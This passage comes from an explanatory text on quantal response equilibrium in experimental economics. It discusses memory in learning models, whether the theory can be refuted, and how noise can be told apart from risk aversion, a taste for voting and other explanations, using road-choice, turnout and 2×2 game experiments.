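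With a = 48 and no memory, the group would swing between almost nobody and almost everybody on the side road, but nothing like this happened in the experiment. By the stability condition from the previous section, a large population with k = 48 settles only if σ is below 0.17, so if the discounted rule describes these participants at all, they must have had long memories.

This agrees with estimates from other games. Camerer and Ho fitted their learning model to three sets of experimental data in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999). People generally kept between 80% and 100% of past attractions each period, so σ was between 0 and 0.2. Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) later replaced the fixed forgetting rate with one that changes during play, so that people forget faster when others suddenly behave differently.

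We cannot tell from Camerer and Ho's estimates whether people add or average past payoffs, because the estimates range from one extreme to the other across games. We cannot tell from the path of play in a single game either, because the two rules differ only in how they scale the intensity of choice. But forgetting moves the equilibrium only if people add, so an experimenter could test this by changing how much people remember, for instance by displaying past delays, and checking whether the average share moves.

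Camerer and Ho also found that people give payoffs from options they did not choose only about half the weight of payoffs they received. This underweighting can be mistaken for noise. In the two-road example with b = 0.2, suppose that drivers with perfect memory add up delays and give half weight to the delay on the road they did not take. The narrow road then carries 25.7% of traffic in the long run. An analyst who assumed equal weights would infer a k of about 19, but k would be infinite if these drivers gave both delays full weight.

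Selten and colleagues also classified individual participants by how they reacted to good and bad payoffs. About 44% were direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad payoff. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to stay after a bad payoff and leave after a good one, perhaps because they expected others to react to the latest delays. The remaining 42% showed no strong tendency. Contrary responders dampen the swings that direct responders cause, so an analyst who fits one rule to the whole group will underestimate how sharply direct responders react.

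### Can an experiment refute quantal response equilibrium?

Goeree and colleagues accept Haile and colleagues' point that quantal response equilibrium can match any data if the shocks are unrestricted. They reply that almost all applications assume independent shocks with the same distribution for every option, an assumption that excludes some behaviour. They add that the same objection would apply to the logit and probit models of individual choice, which economists use with the same assumption.

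Experimenters usually pool choices from many people. The pooled choices keep the regularity properties from *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, so, as Golman points out, an experiment can still refute the theory when participants differ.

The theory may still rule out little in a single game. If one strategy is dominated, for example, the theory allows its average frequency to be anywhere from zero to 50%, which Goeree and colleagues admit is a weak restriction for a single prisoner's dilemma. The restriction becomes much stronger when one value of λ has to fit several games.

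Goeree and colleagues compare the logit equilibrium with the results of two experiments by Cooper and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, players earned 8 each if both cooperated and 3.5 each if both defected, while a player who defected alone earned 10 and left the other with nothing. With λ = 0.4, the logit equilibrium has 22% cooperation, and the observed rate in the second half of the experiment was between 20% and 25%. In the battle of the sexes, the equilibrium with the same λ has players giving way 39% of the time, and the observed rate was 37%. Goeree and colleagues caution that λ need not be the same in experiments with different participants and payment rules, so a poor fit with a single λ would not have refuted the theory.

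Merlo and Palfrey used a single λ for all six kinds of election. Their model predicts overall turnout of 44%, 35% and 32% in elections with 9, 27 and 51 voters, and the observed rates were 44%, 34% and 33%. This is much better evidence than a separate fit for each size would be, since they could not tune a single λ to each rate independently.

Kuo and Wang found turnout above one half, which is hard to reconcile with independent, identically distributed shocks if participants care only about their own points. Experiments can therefore contradict the theory. Kuo and Wang then added a payoff for the pleasure of winning as the minority, which they estimated at 16.7 points. Their model can then explain high turnout in both parties, because the majority must respond to the minority's higher turnout. But a theory that allows new payoffs after the fact is difficult to refute, even when the noise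 is tightly restricted.

### Rival explanations

Risk aversion can produce the same shift as noise. In the battle of the sexes, suppose that players make no errors but value the payoffs of 2 for giving way and 6 for insisting by their square roots. They are then indifferent when

√2 × (1 − x) = √6 × x

The solution is x = 0.366, almost exactly the 37% that Cooper and colleagues observed. We therefore can't tell from this one average whether players were noisy or averse to risk.

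Larger payoffs could distinguish between the two explanations. If every payoff were four times as large, players with square-root preferences would still give way 36.6% of the time, because both sides of the equation would double. Under the logit rule, k would rise from 4.4 to 17.7 and the rate would fall to about 30%, if the shocks did not grow with the payoffs.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the two-road results. Each extra user adds 3 minutes to the travel time on the side road but only 2 on the main road, so travel times vary more on the side road. Risk-averse participants would avoid the side road and bring its average below 5.72 people, but the observed averages are higher.

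In market entry games, the best way to distinguish noise from other explanations is to compare small and large capacities. A taste for entering would raise entry at every capacity, and risk aversion would lower it at every capacity if staying out gives a certain payoff. Noise raises entry at small capacities and lowers it at large ones. The turnout data have a similar pattern, since people vote more than Nash predicts in large elections and less in the smallest ones, so a constant taste for voting can't be the whole explanation.

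Merlo and Palfrey compared noise with several other explanations of turnout by treating the highest possible cost of voting as unknown and estimating it from the choices under each model. The true value was 0.55 times the value of winning. The estimate was 0.57 in the model with noise and purely selfish voters, and 0.59 when the model also included concern for other members of the party. The estimated concern was close to zero.

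With a taste for voting added to the model, the estimated highest cost was 0.84, but with a standard error of 0.30. The estimated taste was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily have been zero. Merlo and Palfrey explain that a taste for voting was hard to distinguish from higher costs in their data. They had excluded the three-voter elections, where a taste for voting and noise have opposite effects on turnout.

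In a fourth model, voters try to follow the rule that would be best for their party if all its members followed it. This model fitted average turnout about as well as the others, but its estimate of the highest voting cost was 5.90, more than ten times the true value. Under the first three models, raising turnout by ten percentage points would take a subsidy of 0.13 times the value of winning, while under the fourth it would take 1.43 times that value. A good fit to average turnout was therefore not enough to identify why people voted.

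Mistaken beliefs, which logit equilibrium rules out, are another possible explanation. *On public Opinion Polls* tests the idea that members of a party with a slight majority overestimate the probability that their vote will be decisive. Such voters could respond perfectly to their beliefs and still vote too often.

Selten and colleagues explain their road data with a learning model that has no logit rule. Simulated participants choose among four strategies: always taking the main road, always taking the side road, responding directly and responding contrarily. They choose each strategy with probability proportional to the payoffs it has earned so far plus a starting value. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting values, and only one brought all six statistics within the range observed in the experiment. With that combination, an average of 5.88 simulated participants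 took the side road, with a standard deviation of 1.65, and there were 5.17 road changes per period.

This model reproduces the low variation, which a model with identical logit drivers cannot do. Simulated participants all have the same starting values, but different early experiences lead them to settle on different strategies. Selten and colleagues chose four starting values to match six statistics from the same experiment, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than an accurate prediction for a new pair of roads would be.

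In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (2008), Selten and Chmura compared five theories of average play, using 12 games with two roles that groups of eight played for 200 periods. Besides Nash and quantal response equilibrium, they tested two theories in which players respond to small samples of past choices or payoffs. They also tested impulse balance equilibrium, in which each player's regrets about the two options balance out, with losses counting double. Impulse balance equilibrium fitted best, followed by the two sampling theories, quantal response equilibrium and Nash equilibrium.

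Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in this analysis. After they corrected the errors, Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four concepts performed about equally well. Using data from other experiments, they also showed that impulse balance equilibrium owed much of its success to the extra weight on losses. When they gave losses extra weight in the other three concepts, all three fitted better than impulse balance equilibrium.
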